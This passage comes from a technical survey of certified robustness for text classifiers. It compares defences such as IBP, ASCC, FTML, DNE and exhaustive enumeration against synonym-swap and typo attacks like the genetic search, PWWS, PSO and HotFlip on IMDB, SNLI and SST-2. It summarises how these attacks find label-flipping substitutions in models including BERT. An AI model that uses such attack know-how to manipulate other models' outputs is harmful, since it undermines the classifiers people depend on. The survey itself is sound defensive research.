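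They also introduced their own defence, Fast Triplet Metric Learning (FTML), which neither GBM nor S-GBT includes in its table. FTML adds a term to the normal loss that pulls each word's vector towards those of its synonyms and pushes it away from randomly chosen words until they are a set distance apart. Clean accuracy was lowest without the push, probably because words with several meanings pull unrelated groups of synonyms together.

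In the table below, the clean cost is the drop from the normally trained network's clean accuracy, and the attack columns give the range over the three attacks. The S-GBT attack figures are rescaled to cover all reviews, because the published ones cover only those that the network classified correctly before the attack.

| Training | CNN clean | CNN clean cost | CNN under attack | BiLSTM clean | BiLSTM clean cost | BiLSTM under attack |
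|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 89.7 | – | 0.6–2.6 | 89.1 | – | 0.2–1.6 |
| Certified (IBP) | 81.7 | 8.0 | 75.9–76.0 | 77.6 | 11.5 | 67.5–67.8 |
| ASCC | 84.8 | 4.9 | 74.0–75.5 | 84.3 | 4.8 | 74.2–76.8 |
| ATFL | 85.0 | 4.7 | 63.6–66.8 | 85.1 | 4.0 | 72.2–75.5 |
| Synonym encoding | 87.6 | 2.1 | 61.5–63.5 | 86.8 | 2.3 | 61.9–63.7 |
| FTML | 88.1 | 1.6 | 81.1–81.4 | 87.2 | 1.9 | 78.8–79.2 |
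| GBM | 90.2 | −0.5 | 76.3–84.3 | 89.6 | −0.5 | 76.8–84.3 |
| S-GBT (rescaled) | 79.4 | 10.3 | 63.8–73.3 | 88.4 | 0.7 | 75.7–81.7 |

On the CNN, certified training lowers clean accuracy by 3.1 points more than ASCC does. Its attack accuracy is 0.5 to 1.9 points higher, which is within the sampling error for 1,000 reviews. The gap is widest on the BiLSTM, whose bounds are probably the loosest. There, certified training's clean accuracy is 6.7 points lower than ASCC's, and its attack accuracy is 6.7 to 9.0 points lower.

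The 3.1-point difference on the CNN depends on how each method is tuned. Dong and colleagues chose settings for the highest robustness, and their ASCC-trained CNN had 81.7% clean accuracy and 78.2% under the genetic attack, compared with the 81.0% and 75.0% they list for the certified CNN. Nearly all of ASCC's advantage here is in accuracy under attack. In their LSTM results, ASCC is also ahead on both measures, with 82.5% and 79.0% against 76.8% and 64.7%.

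The shape of the region searched matters too. Dong and colleagues also trained networks against shifts in any direction within a ball around each word vector. The LSTM trained this way lost 3.9 points of clean accuracy and was still only 20.1% accurate under the genetic attack.

FTML provides the most direct evidence on why the certified CNN loses 8 points of clean accuracy. FTML's CNN loses only 1.6 points and still classifies 81% of reviews correctly under each of the three attacks. If its robust accuracy is close to 81%, robustness to synonym swaps does not in itself require an 8-point loss, and most of the certified CNN's loss comes from IBP or from how Jia and colleagues trained with it. But 81% is only an upper bound on robust accuracy, and these results provide no lower bound.

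There is some reason to think that FTML's robustness is real. It moves many synonyms very close together, so swapping them barely changes the network's input. After training, "substantial" was on average 0.0004 away from one group of its synonyms and 6.69 away from an unrelated group. But it was still 3.85 away from a second group of its synonyms, so some permitted swaps can still change the input considerably.

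GBM's half-point gain in clean accuracy over normal training may come from differences in setup. The normally trained networks in its table are the ones from Yang and colleagues, while the GBM networks have their own training settings and keep their word vectors fixed. On S4, a newer type of sequence model, accuracy with the same penalty was only 42.6% to 52.6% under three attacks, so the penalty's success on the other two architectures does not necessarily carry over.

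The S-GBT CNN's 10.3-point accuracy loss, by contrast, may overstate the effect of adversarial training. The model uses tanh instead of ReLU because ReLU's second derivative is zero almost everywhere, and this change may account for part of the loss.

Certified training can also be slow. Yang and colleagues needed 48 minutes for one pass through IMDB with the certified BiLSTM, compared with 6 minutes for ASCC and 1 minute for normal training. This slowdown is far greater than the factor of two to four that Jia and colleagues reported. In the GBM experiments, certified training of a BiLSTM took just under five minutes per pass, so much of the difference probably comes from software and hardware. On the CNN, Yang and colleagues measured 1 minute for certified training, 2 minutes for ASCC and 15 minutes for ATFL.

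### Whether the attacks used only permitted swaps

A certificate covers only the swaps in its substitution set, so an attack that uses other words doesn't test it. In one comparison, Dong and colleagues let PWWS use such words by dropping the language-model filter, which they kept for the genetic attack. The certified CNN had 69.5% accuracy under PWWS, below the 74.2% that Jia and colleagues had certified. For the LSTM, the figures were 59.6% and 63.0%.

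The CNN's clean and genetic-attack figures match those of Jia and colleagues, so this appears to be the same network. Permitted swaps alone should not push its accuracy below the certified level, so PWWS probably used neighbours that the filter would have removed. The comparison therefore partly measures robustness to swaps that the certificate does not cover.

Yang and colleagues define synonyms for all their attacks as the same counter-fitted neighbours that certified training uses. Consistent with this, the certified CNN's accuracy differs by only 0.1 points across the three attacks. They also limit the share of words an attack may change. The certificate has no such limit, so the certified network is trained to withstand changes that these attacks cannot make.

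The GBM and S-GBT experiments appear less uniform. Both papers describe PWWS as drawing on WordNet and PSO on HowNet, a database that breaks meanings into basic units. Only the genetic attack uses counter-fitted neighbours. Both papers also mention the usual limit of eight neighbours, but it isn't clear whether this applied to the attacks.

If it didn't, the GBM rows and the reprinted rows come from different tests. That could explain why GBM's CNN scores 84.3% under PSO but only about 76% under the other two attacks, while the older defences score similarly under all three. PSO did more damage than PWWS on the S4 model, so GBM's higher score under PSO doesn't show that PSO was simply the weaker attack. The fairest comparison is under the genetic attack, where GBM's CNN scores 76.6%, 0.6 points above certified training and 4.8 points below FTML.

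### What GBM and S-GBT call certified

*Bridging Robustness and Generalization Against Word Substitution Attacks in NLP* reports 84.3% "certified robust accuracy" on IMDB, 16.7 points above IBP. Its table shows that these are accuracies under the PSO attack, 84.3% for the BiLSTM and 67.6% for the IBP network, rather than percentages of reviews with a robustness proof.

*S-GBT* similarly reports 90.7% certified robust accuracy for a CNN on the topic-classification dataset Yahoo! Answers. But the 90.7% is the share of correctly classified texts that survived PSO. It cannot be certified accuracy, because the network's clean accuracy is only 63.3%. The share of all texts is about 0.633 × 0.907, or 57.4%, compared with 67.3% for GBM in the same table.

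The same adjustment changes the IMDB results. S-GBT's BiLSTM has 85.6% accuracy under the genetic attack, 7.8 points above GBM. S-GBT's clean accuracy is 88.4%, so it correctly classifies about 0.884 × 0.856, or 75.7%, of all reviews under attack.

The comparison with GBM's 77.8% depends on whether the GBM experiments removed misclassified reviews before the attack. The GBM paper describes an attack on 1,000 randomly sampled reviews, defines the result as the model's accuracy under attack, and doesn't mention removing any reviews. On that reading, S-GBT is 2.1 points behind. If the experiments did remove misclassified reviews, the comparable GBM figure would be 0.896 × 0.778, or 69.7%, and S-GBT would be 6 points ahead.

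For the CNN, S-GBT is less accurate than GBM under the genetic, PWWS and PSO attacks, whether or not GBM's figures count all reviews. Under the genetic attack, S-GBT's 83.0% becomes 65.9% of all reviews, compared with 76.6% for GBM if its figure counts all reviews and 69.1% if it doesn't. S-GBT's clean accuracy is also more than 10 points lower.

Both inequalities could in principle certify robustness. For each review, one would take the largest shift that any permitted substitute causes in each coordinate, apply the inequality, carry the result through the remaining layers, and check that the correct class still has the highest logit. The share of reviews that pass would be a certified accuracy, which could be compared with the 74.2% of Jia and colleagues. Neither paper reports this share. The GBM inequality is so loose for a CNN on long reviews that the share could be very low even if the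 network is robust.

### Why attack accuracy cannot replace a certificate

ASCC's accuracy under attack, 74.0% to 75.5%, is close to the 74.2% that Jia and colleagues certified for their CNN, but only the certified figure is a lower bound. A stronger attack might reduce ASCC's accuracy, and these results don't show by how much.

The choice of attack makes a noticeable difference to measured robustness. Yang and colleagues also tested an attack that has access only to the predicted label. ATFL's CNN had 72.8% accuracy under that attack and 63.6% under PWWS, so using only the first would overestimate its robustness by at least 9 points. The certified CNN had 76.6% and 75.9% under the same two attacks. Exhaustive search can determine a network's true robustness on short texts, though not on most IMDB reviews, and it finds failures in adversarially trained networks that other searches miss.

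For individual reviews, certification also shows which predictions no permitted swap can change, so a user could accept those and have a person check the rest. A failed attack on a review does not guarantee that every other permitted swap would fail too.

Yang, Liu and He (2025), in *Synonym-unaware Fast Adversarial Training against Textual Adversarial Attacks*, question training against a fixed synonym list, because a defender rarely knows which synonyms an attacker will use and many defences weaken when the two lists differ. Their method needs no such list and trains pretrained language models on shifted word vectors. It finds a harmful shift with a single gradient step, starting from the direction that was harmful for the same text in the previous pass. They test it on IMDB and other datasets against attacks that choose substitutes by vector distance or with a language model, and against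 some that alter individual letters.

The objection applies to certified training as much as to ASCC and FTML, since all three rely on a list of neighbours. A certified network's accuracy can fall below its guarantee when the attacker's list is longer than the one used in training, as happened under unfiltered PWWS, where accuracy was 69.5%. Training without a list may protect against more kinds of attack, but it gives no guarantee against any of them.

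## Entailment on SNLI

Jia and colleagues also trained certified models on SNLI, where the attacker may change only the short hypothesis and not the premise.

They tested two networks. The bag-of-words network adds up the word vectors of each sentence separately, concatenates the two sums and passes them through three further layers. Because the premise can't change, its sum has an interval of width zero, and only the hypothesis contributes uncertainty. The other network, *decomposable attention*, compares the words of the two sentences and gives each word a new vector that reflects its closest matches in the other sentence, so a swap in the hypothesis can also alter the premise's vectors.

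The results on all 9,824 test pairs were as follows:

| Training | Network | Attack accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | Bag of words | 40.5 | 2.3 |
| Normal | Decomposable attention | 40.3 | 1.4 |
| Data augmentation | Bag of words | 68.5 | 7.7 |
| Data augmentation | Decomposable attention | 70.8 | 1.4 |
| Certified | Bag of words | 75.0 | 72.7 |
| Certified | Decomposable attention | 73.7 | 72.4 |

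With this many pairs, the standard error is about 0.4 points. Jia and colleagues report clean accuracy only for the bag-of-words network, where certified training lowers it from 83% to 79%. A perfect verifier could raise certified accuracy by at most 2.3 points for this network and 1.3 points for decomposable attention.

### Why the losses are smaller than on IMDB

The 4-point clean cost is half of what the CNN loses on IMDB. Short hypotheses are a likely reason, since training has fewer word ranges to shrink. Alzantot and colleagues saw the effect of length from the attacker's side. Their genetic search succeeded on 97% of film reviews but only 70% of SNLI pairs, and they attribute the difference to sentence length. (Their SNLI attack also had a narrower aim, which was to turn entailment into contradiction or the reverse.)

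The SNLI and IMDB experiments differ in more than text length. Jia and colleagues used a lower κ on SNLI, so the loss on unmodified text had half the total weight instead of a fifth. The comparison is also between a bag-of-words network and a CNN. In later experiments, decomposable attention lost about 5 points of clean accuracy on SNLI, so the drop there is not always half of that on IMDB.

Data augmentation comes much closer to certified training on SNLI than on IMDB. Its accuracy under attack is 6.5 points lower for bag of words and 2.9 points lower for decomposable attention, compared with about 40 points lower for the CNN on IMDB. This is partly because each example has fewer variants to cover: a hypothesis with three replaceable words, each with nine possible forms, has only 729. SNLI also has more than 20 times as many training examples as IMDB, so augmentation shows the network many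 of the same swaps repeatedly in different sentences.

Random swaps are also closer to the worst case in a short text. Suppose each replaceable word can move the network's score by one unit in either direction. Random swaps partly cancel, so with n words they typically move the score by about √n, whereas an attacker can move it by n. With 4 words, random swaps typically move the score by about 2 units, and an attacker can move it by 4. With 100 words, the figures are 10 and 100, so the random copies used in training include nothing close to the attacker's version.

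As on IMDB, the low certified accuracy of the augmented networks may come mostly from wide IBP bounds. Trying every variant would have shown whether the networks were robust on many of the hypotheses, but Jia and colleagues report only results from the search and the IBP bounds.

### Comparison with training that gives no proof

Dong and colleagues tested ASCC, which trains against harmful points between the word vectors, on the same two architectures. Their results under the genetic attack were:

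| Network | Training | Clean | Clean cost | Under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bag of words | Normal | 80.1 | – | 28.8 |
| Bag of words | Certified | 79.4 | 0.7 | 75.0 |
| Bag of words | ASCC | 77.2 | 2.9 | 76.3 |
| Decomposable attention | Normal | 82.6 | – | 30.2 |
| Decomposable attention | Certified | 77.1 | 5.5 | 73.7 |
| Decomposable attention | ASCC | 76.3 | 6.3 | 74.5 |

On SNLI, unlike on IMDB, ASCC keeps less clean accuracy than certified training, but it is about one point more accurate under attack. Dong and colleagues chose the settings for robustness, so a different setting might reverse the order on clean accuracy. They also list 77.8% clean accuracy elsewhere for what appears to be the same bag-of-words ASCC network, which would mean that ASCC loses 2.3 points of clean accuracy.

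Certified training lowers the bag-of-words network's clean accuracy by 0.7 points here, compared with 4 points in the experiments of Jia and colleagues. The certified networks have nearly the same clean accuracy in both papers, but the normally trained network scores 80.1% here and 83% in theirs. Alzantot and colleagues also reached 83% by adding up word vectors, though with wider layers. The normal network here could probably have done better, so 0.7 points may understate the drop.

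*Defense against Adversarial Attacks in NLP via Dirichlet Neighborhood Ensemble* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2020) compared more methods and ran the genetic attack both with and without the language-model filter, which removes 65% of the substitutes on average. The paper's own method, DNE, trains on random mixtures of the vectors for a word, its synonyms and the synonyms of those synonyms, and uses gradient steps to make the mixtures more harmful. At test time, it averages the predictions for several random mixtures. The "random swaps" baseline replaces words at random during both training and testing, so it differs from the data augmentation above.

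| Network | Training | Clean | Attack with filter | Attack without filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bag of words | Normal | 80.4 | 38.3 | 6.6 |
| Bag of words | Random swaps | 79.0 | 44.4 | 27.8 |
| Bag of words | Adversarial | 80.4 | 71.0 | 59.5 |
| Bag of words | Certified | 79.3 | 75.0 | 71.0 |
| Bag of words | DNE | 79.8 | 75.3 | 71.5 |
| Decomposable attention | Normal | 81.9 | 39.2 | 6.7 |
| Decomposable attention | Random swaps | 80.3 | 51.1 | 30.6 |
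| Decomposable attention | Adversarial | 81.9 | 73.8 | 65.2 |
| Decomposable attention | Certified | 77.3 | 73.7 | 70.5 |
| Decomposable attention | DNE | 80.2 | 76.7 | 74.6 |

For bag of words, DNE and certified training are within half a point of each other on every measure. DNE gives no certificate, so for this simple network certified training seems to provide one with almost no loss of accuracy. For decomposable attention, DNE is 2.9 points ahead on unmodified text and 3 to 4 points ahead under attack. These gaps are roughly what one would expect if IBP's bounds are loose for attention, although the attack figures come from only 1,000 pairs.

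Ordinary adversarial training looks even cheaper at first. It costs no clean accuracy at all and, with decomposable attention, matches certified training under the filtered attack. But without the filter it loses 8.6 points there and 11.5 for bag of words, while certified training, which never applies the filter, loses 3 to 4. (The unfiltered figures can fall below the certified accuracy because the certificates don't cover the extra swaps.)

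### Swaps that change the correct label

Replacing a word with a near-synonym can change an entailment label more easily than a sentiment label. *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (Gururangan, Swayamdipta et al., 2018) quotes the premise "Two dogs are running through a field" from the SNLI annotation guidelines. This premise entails the hypothesis "Two dogs are running". Replacing "dogs" in the hypothesis with the broader word "animals" preserves the entailment, because every dog is an animal. Replacing it with the narrower word "puppies" changes the correct label to neutral, because the dogs might be fully grown.

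If the substitution set includes "puppies", a network that predicts "neutral" for the new sentence is correct but counts as not robust. As with "worst" and "toughest" on IMDB, certified training then pushes the network to treat the two words alike, which lowers accuracy on unmodified pairs whose label depends on the distinction.

It is unclear how often the standard lists allow such swaps. Alzantot and colleagues had volunteers check altered texts, but the volunteers judged only film reviews, so their judgements don't cover entailment. In one SNLI attack, the premise describes a runner who "strives for the finish line", and the search changes "runner" to "racer" in the hypothesis "A runner wants to head for the finish line". The network's prediction changes from entailment to contradiction, which is plainly wrong. But a strict reader might choose neutral, since someone can run towards a finish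 line without racing.

*Quantifying Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2022) provides some indirect evidence. It tested normally trained networks on every possible swap of up to four words, with at most five substitutes per word from HowNet. A single swap could change the prediction of BERT, a pretrained language model, on 71% of SNLI pairs, compared with 57% for a BiLSTM. On IMDB film reviews the order was reversed, with 13% for BERT and 16% for the BiLSTM. BERT is more accurate than the BiLSTM on unmodified SNLI pairs, so it may respond to more of the swaps that really change the label. Nobody checked the labels of the altered pairs, so this remains a guess.

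### Answering from the hypothesis alone

A classifier can do well on SNLI without reading the premise. Gururangan and colleagues trained a simple text classifier on hypotheses alone and got 67.0% of the test set right, compared with 34.3% for always choosing the most common label. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) reports 72% for a hypothesis-only BERT classifier on a filtered version of SNLI. The best certified accuracy, 72.7%, is only 5.7 points above the simple classifier's score. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the certified network, because the hypothesis-only scores are for unmodified text and would be lower under attack.

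The clues come from how crowd workers wrote the hypotheses. They saw a premise and wrote one hypothesis for each label, often using general words such as "outdoors" and "animal" for entailment, and negations such as "nobody" and "no" for contradiction. *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026) finds the same link between negation and contradiction. Length is another clue, since the median neutral hypothesis has 9 words, while 60% of entailed ones have 7 or fewer.

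No permitted swap changes the length of a hypothesis, so a certified network can safely rely on length. The bag-of-words network adds its vectors instead of averaging them, which makes length easy to recover. Word overlap with the premise is much more fragile, because one swap can break a complete match. According to Gururangan and colleagues, 8.8% of entailed hypotheses consist entirely of words from the premise, compared with 0.2% of the others. Certified training might therefore make a network rely less on comparing the two sentences and more on clues in the hypothesis.

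One way to test this is to measure certified accuracy on the "hard" pairs, which the hypothesis-only classifier gets wrong. A normally trained decomposable attention network scored 92.4% on the easy pairs and 69.4% on the hard ones. Jia and colleagues don't split their results this way. If their bag-of-words certificates covered every easy pair, they would cover only about 17% of the hard ones, since (72.7 − 67.0) / 33.0 ≈ 0.17. The true share is probably higher, but the published figures don't rule out 17%.

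### Later results and the distance to pretrained models

No new SNLI result for certified training seems to have appeared since 2021, and later work on certification has mostly used other datasets. *Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention* (2022) reports certified results on IMDB and YELP reviews. *CluCERT* (2025), which certifies large language models, reports them on SST-2, news articles and mathematics problems. The GBM and S-GBT experiments cover only IMDB and Yahoo! Answers.

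The closest thing to a later certified figure is the exhaustive check by Yang, Huang and colleagues, which gives the share of SNLI pairs that survive every choice of up to a given number of swaps:

| Network | 1 swap | 2 swaps | 3 swaps | 4 swaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiLSTM | 43.1 | 23.1 | 17.5 | 15.4 |
| BERT | 28.6 | 12.0 | 7.6 | 6.4 |

These certificates are exact because the computer tries every variant. But they come from normally trained networks, a sample of 200 test examples and different synonym lists, so they can't be compared directly with the 72.7% of Jia and colleagues. The few pairs that survive four swaps may also be unusually easy to certify. For BERT, checking one took 0.04 seconds on average, which suggests that most had very few variants to try.

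Yang, Huang and colleagues measured 90.5% accuracy for BERT on unmodified pairs, the same figure that Zhou and colleagues reported in 2020. The certified bag-of-words network reaches 79%, which is 11.5 points lower. Certified training accounts for 4 of those points. The other 7.5 are the gap between a normally trained bag-of-words network and BERT, which comes from using such a small network. Newer pretrained models are probably further ahead, since BERT was one of the earliest.

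Zhou and colleagues left the entry for certified BERT blank because it was unclear whether IBP could be applied to it. They did train BERT with DNE, which gave 89.3% accuracy on clean text and 80.0% under the filtered attack. The accuracy under attack was 5 points higher than the certified bag-of-words network's. Under the unfiltered attack, BERT's accuracy fell to 61.6%, more than 9 points below the much simpler certified network's.

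## Short sentences checked exhaustively on SST

Jia and colleagues could only place the robust accuracy of the IMDB and SNLI networks between their certified accuracy and their accuracy under attack. Huang and colleagues measured robust accuracy exactly on SST-2 by allowing at most three synonym swaps per sentence and trying every variant. If 16 words of a sentence have two synonyms each, there are 1 + 32 + 480 + 4,480 = 4,993 variants with at most three swaps, which a small network can classify quickly. Without the cap, there are 3^16, or about 43 million.

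The network is a CNN with one convolutional layer of 100 filters, each covering five words. The layer's output passes through ReLU, an average over the sentence and a final affine layer. The GloVe vectors stay fixed during training. The training set has 67,349 examples instead of 6,920 because it includes labelled phrases as well as whole sentences. The test set is the usual 1,821 sentences.

Huang and colleagues compared certified training with normal training, data augmentation and adversarial training. Their data augmentation gives half the weight to the loss on a randomly chosen variant. Their adversarial training instead gives that half to the loss on a harmful variant found with the gradient-based attack from *HotFlip* (2017).

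### How the bounds use the cap on swaps

A box around all the permitted word vectors would let every word change at once, which ignores the cap. Huang and colleagues use a *simplex* instead. Let x be the list of all the word vectors in the original sentence, and let p₁ to p_M be the corresponding lists for the sentences with exactly one swap. If the attacker may make up to δ swaps, the corners of the simplex are x itself and the points

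v_m = x + δ (p_m − x)

and the simplex is the convex hull of these corners. For δ = 3, each corner other than x is three times as far from x as the single-swap sentence it comes from.

Because of this stretching, the simplex contains every permitted sentence. Three swaps a, b and c at different positions produce the list x + (p_a − x) + (p_b − x) + (p_c − x). This equals (v_a + v_b + v_c)/3, the average of three corners. With fewer swaps, the leftover weight goes to x.

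Suppose a sentence has a score of 5, the prediction is correct as long as the score stays above 0, and an attacker can swap up to three of ten words, each of which has a substitute that lowers the score by 1. A box lets all ten words change and gives a lower limit of −5, so the certificate fails. The worst corner of the simplex has a score of 5 − 3 = 2, which is the true worst case for three swaps.

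The simplex is less precise when some swaps do more harm than others. If one swap lowers the score by 2 and the other nine lower it by 0.5 each, the true worst-case score is still 2. The simplex counts the most harmful swap three times and gives a bound of −1, while the box gives −1.5.

The simplex can be looser than the box. If the other nine swaps had no effect, the box would give the correct limit of 3, while the simplex would still give −1. Both limits are valid, so a verifier could compute both and keep the better one. *Automatic Perturbation Analysis for Scalable Certified Robustness and Beyond* (Xu, Shi and colleagues, 2020) uses dynamic programming to find the worst combination of swaps under a linear bound, which avoids counting one swap several times.

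After the first layer, IBP replaces the simplex with intervals. Each hidden value's interval runs from its smallest to its largest value over all the corners, so IBP has to evaluate the first layer once per corner, at most 49 times per sentence for synonym swaps.

*Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance* (Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher, 2025) reports that Huang and colleagues compute the intervals after the network averages over the sentence. This preserves more of the benefit of the cap, because starting the intervals before averaging would let every five-word window take its own worst value at the same time, as if swaps occurred throughout the sentence.

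### The trade with synonym swaps

Robust accuracy in this table comes from trying all the variants, of which a sentence has at most 5,136:

| Training | Clean | Under attack | Robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 84.8 | 71.3 | 69.8 |
| Adversarial | 85.0 | 76.8 | 74.6 |
| Data augmentation | 85.4 | 72.7 | 71.6 |
| Certified | 81.7 | 77.2 | 76.5 |

Certified training lowers clean accuracy by 3.1 points and raises robust accuracy by 6.7 points compared with normal training. Adversarial training raises robust accuracy by 4.8 points without lowering clean accuracy. Compared with adversarial training, certified training is 3.3 points lower on clean accuracy (about 60 test sentences) and 1.9 points higher on robust accuracy (about 35). Each accuracy has a standard error of about 1 point, so the 1.9-point gain could be partly chance.

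The better method depends on the share *a* of texts that an attacker alters. If the attacker always finds a variant the classifier mislabels when one exists, overall accuracy is 85.0 − 10.4*a* for adversarial training and 81.7 − 5.2*a* for certified training. Certified training is more accurate only if *a* is above 63%.

The benefit is small partly because three swaps do limited damage. The normally trained network classifies every variant correctly for 69.8% of the sentences, whereas the normally trained IMDB networks scored below 10% when attacked with unlimited swaps.

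### A failure that the attack missed

One positive test sentence reads "it's the kind of pigeonhole-resisting romp that hollywood too rarely provides". The network classified it correctly, and HotFlip found no variant that changed the prediction. Trying every variant showed that replacing "provides" with "gives" made the network predict "negative".

HotFlip missed this even though it takes only one swap and each sentence has at most a few dozen single-swap variants. HotFlip, like the gradient attack of Wang and colleagues, only estimates the effect of each swap, whereas exhaustive checking runs the network on every variant.

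With synonym swaps, counting the failures the attack missed lowers measured accuracy by only 0.7 to 2.2 points. The drop is largest for the adversarially trained network, probably because it was trained against the same attack used to test it. The ranking of the four methods stays the same.

### Typos and larger attack spaces

Huang and colleagues repeated the experiment with a network that processes SST sentences letter by letter. The attacker could introduce up to three typos, each replacing a character with one next to it on the keyboard. This gives a sentence as many as 1,436,026 variants, about 280 times the maximum with synonym substitutions.

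| Training | Clean | Under attack | Robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 79.8 | 36.5 | 10.3 |
| Adversarial | 79.0 | 74.9 | 25.8 |
| Data augmentation | 79.8 | 37.8 | 13.7 |
| Certified | 74.2 | 73.1 | 73.1 |

Adversarial training gives higher clean accuracy than certified training, and higher accuracy under the HotFlip attack. But for 49% of the test sentences, the adversarially trained network withstands HotFlip and fails on some other combination of typos. The certified network has the same accuracy under HotFlip as under the exhaustive check.

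*Robust Encodings* (Jones, Jia and colleagues, 2020) reports that certified training achieved 74.9% robust accuracy in this experiment. The certified network's robust accuracy is actually 73.1%, and the 74.9% figure matches the adversarially trained network's accuracy under HotFlip.

Certified training loses 5.6 points of clean accuracy here, up from 3.1 with synonyms, but its advantage over adversarial training in robust accuracy rises from 1.9 to 47.3 points. By the same calculation as before, certified training is ahead once an attacker alters more than 9% of the texts.

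The loss of clean accuracy doesn't depend only on the number of variants. Huang and colleagues also trained networks to sort AG News articles into four topics, allowing up to two typos per article. An article can have 260,282 variants, about 50 times the maximum for synonym swaps on SST, but the loss of clean accuracy was only 1.9 points. Certified training reached 87.1% robust accuracy, compared with 81.6% for adversarial training.

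Length probably explains some of this, since two typos leave most of a 300-character article intact. Abad Rocamora and colleagues found a similar pattern when they checked every possible single-character edit on SST-2. The sentences on which their network withstood all edits averaged 110 characters, compared with 93 for the others. A large attack space makes it easier for a search to miss failures, but the loss of clean accuracy seems to depend more on how much of a text's evidence the attacker can destroy.

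### When trying every variant is enough

Exhaustive checking works for any network, however it was trained. It therefore proves the adversarially trained synonym network's 74.6% robust accuracy as firmly as the certified network's 76.5%. With at most three synonym swaps on SST, certified training isn't needed for a guarantee. Its only advantage is a possible 1.9-point gain in robust accuracy, and someone who expects few attacks would do better with adversarial training and an exhaustive check.

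IBP would be a poor substitute for the exhaustive check on such a network, because its limits are loose without certified training. Huang and colleagues suspected that one reason was the distance between synonyms in the fixed GloVe vectors. Abad Rocamora and colleagues tested single-character edits on SST-2 and found, by trying every variant, that one of their networks was robust on 48.8% of the sentences, but IBP could certify only 16.1%. IBP was also slightly slower, at 5.2 seconds per sentence instead of 4.2, because it too had to run every variant through the early part of the network.

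Enumeration soon becomes impractical as the number of changes grows. On SST, Huang and colleagues could not use it for four typos or six synonym swaps. Abad Rocamora and colleagues allow the attacker to insert, delete or replace any character, which gives up to 33,742 variants for a single edit. Their exhaustive check ran out of time at two edits.

The alternative method trains a network so that one edit can change the difference between two class scores by at most 1. If the correct class leads by 2.5, no two edits can change the prediction. Checking this takes a few thousandths of a second per sentence, but the networks are much less accurate. On held-out SST-2 examples, clean accuracy fell from 87.2% with normal training to 66.6% for one version of the method. At two edits, the best version certified only 1.8% of the test sentences.

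Enumeration can also replace some of the bounds during training. Zhang, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni (2020), in *Robustness to Programmable String Transformations via Augmented Abstract Training*, tested this on SST-2 with an attacker who may swap one pair of adjacent letters and replace one letter with a neighbour on the keyboard. They compared training that uses interval bounds for both changes with training that tries every letter swap and uses bounds only for the replacements:

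| Training | Clean | Robust |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 77.0 | 23.0 |
| Bounds for both changes | 58.8 | 47.0 |
| Enumerated swaps, bounds for replacements | 70.2 | 48.7 |

Enumerating the swaps raised clean accuracy by 11.4 points without reducing robust accuracy. This is strong evidence that loose bounds during training can cause a large part of the loss in clean accuracy. Bounding both changes requires stretching the region by a factor of two, the total number of permitted changes, so the network must also be robust to points that correspond to a letter swap at double strength. On AG News, by contrast, the two methods had nearly the same robust accuracy, 86.9% with bounds for both changes and 86.8% with enumerated swaps.

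The benefit for word-level changes on SST-2 was smaller. When the attacker could delete two common words such as "the" and make two synonym swaps, the combined method had 79.9% clean and 71.2% robust accuracy, compared with 80.8% and 68.3% for adversarial training with HotFlip. As in the experiment by Huang and colleagues, the more robust method had lower clean accuracy.

Jones and colleagues made it possible to enumerate far larger attack spaces by reducing the number of distinct inputs that reach the classifier. They grouped words that share possible typos and replaced each word or typo with the most common word in its group. The attacker may put one typo into every word, as long as the first and last letters stay the same, which gives an SST-2 sentence 10^97 variants on average. For 66% of the test sentences, all the variants become the same input, and most of the others produce fewer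 than nine distinct inputs.

A computer can therefore check even BERT exhaustively. On SST-2, the method lowered BERT's clean accuracy from 93.8% to 83.1% and gave it 80.7% robust accuracy. Without the defence, BERT scored 8.7% under a search that tried only a tiny fraction of the variants. The method uses no interval bounds, and the 10.7-point drop in clean accuracy arises because BERT can no longer distinguish words in the same group. This is a milder form of the problem with giving all linked synonyms the same vector. Jones and colleagues balance robustness against keeping common words apart, so two words can be in different groups even if a chain of typos connects them. They expect the approach to extend to synonyms, but their experiments cover only typos.

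## Tighter bounds for LSTMs and small transformers on SST-2

Trying every variant avoids the need for bounds, but it works only for small attack spaces. For larger ones, a verifier can compute tighter bounds. In 2020, Xu and colleagues did this on SST-2 for an LSTM and a small transformer, the type of network behind BERT, in which each word's vector depends on all the others through attention. They trained both networks with IBP and with tighter bounds, so the results help show how much accuracy is lost when bounds are loose.

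### Lines instead of numbers

IBP keeps two numbers for each value in the network. *Linear relaxation* keeps two linear functions of the input x, one below the value and one above it:

a·x + b ≤ f(x) ≤ a′·x + b′

for every permitted x. Because the limits still depend on the input, effects that pull in opposite directions can cancel. In the earlier example, two hidden values both equal x and the output is the first minus half the second. Linear bounds give x − x/2 = x/2, which is exact, while IBP's range is three times too wide.

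Affine layers are already linear, so only the activation functions need approximating. Suppose the input z to a ReLU lies between l = −1 and u = 3. The straight line through the two ends of the ReLU's graph lies above it everywhere in between:

ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l) = 0.75(z + 1)

The lower line can be either 0 or z. At z = 0, the upper line gives 0.75, whereas IBP's upper bound is 3 for every z.

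The *backward* method starts at the output and replaces each layer's values with lines in terms of the previous layer, until only the input remains. The lines require l and u for every activation function. Computing these with separate backward passes would be too slow for training, so Xu and colleagues get them from IBP and make a single backward pass for the output. IBP+Backward extends CROWN-IBP, an earlier method for images. On image networks, IBP+Backward took about three to four times as long as normal training, while IBP took roughly twice as long.

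For trained networks, they also use a slower *forward* method, which propagates linear bounds from the input towards the output. Forward+Backward uses the forward method to compute the intermediate bounds and a backward pass to compute the final ones.

Xu and colleagues work through an example network with two inputs and two hidden layers of two ReLUs each. IBP bounds the output between −56 and 32, and the backward method bounds it between −42 and 24.3. The true range is −33 to 18.9, so the backward method removes about 60% of IBP's excess width.

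### Using the limit on swaps

A linear function of a text adds up one contribution per word, so its lowest value can be computed from the permitted words instead of from a box around them. In the toy text, both words give a score of 1, so this method certifies the text where IBP failed. In a deeper network, IBP+Backward still uses boxes for the inner limits, so some looseness remains.

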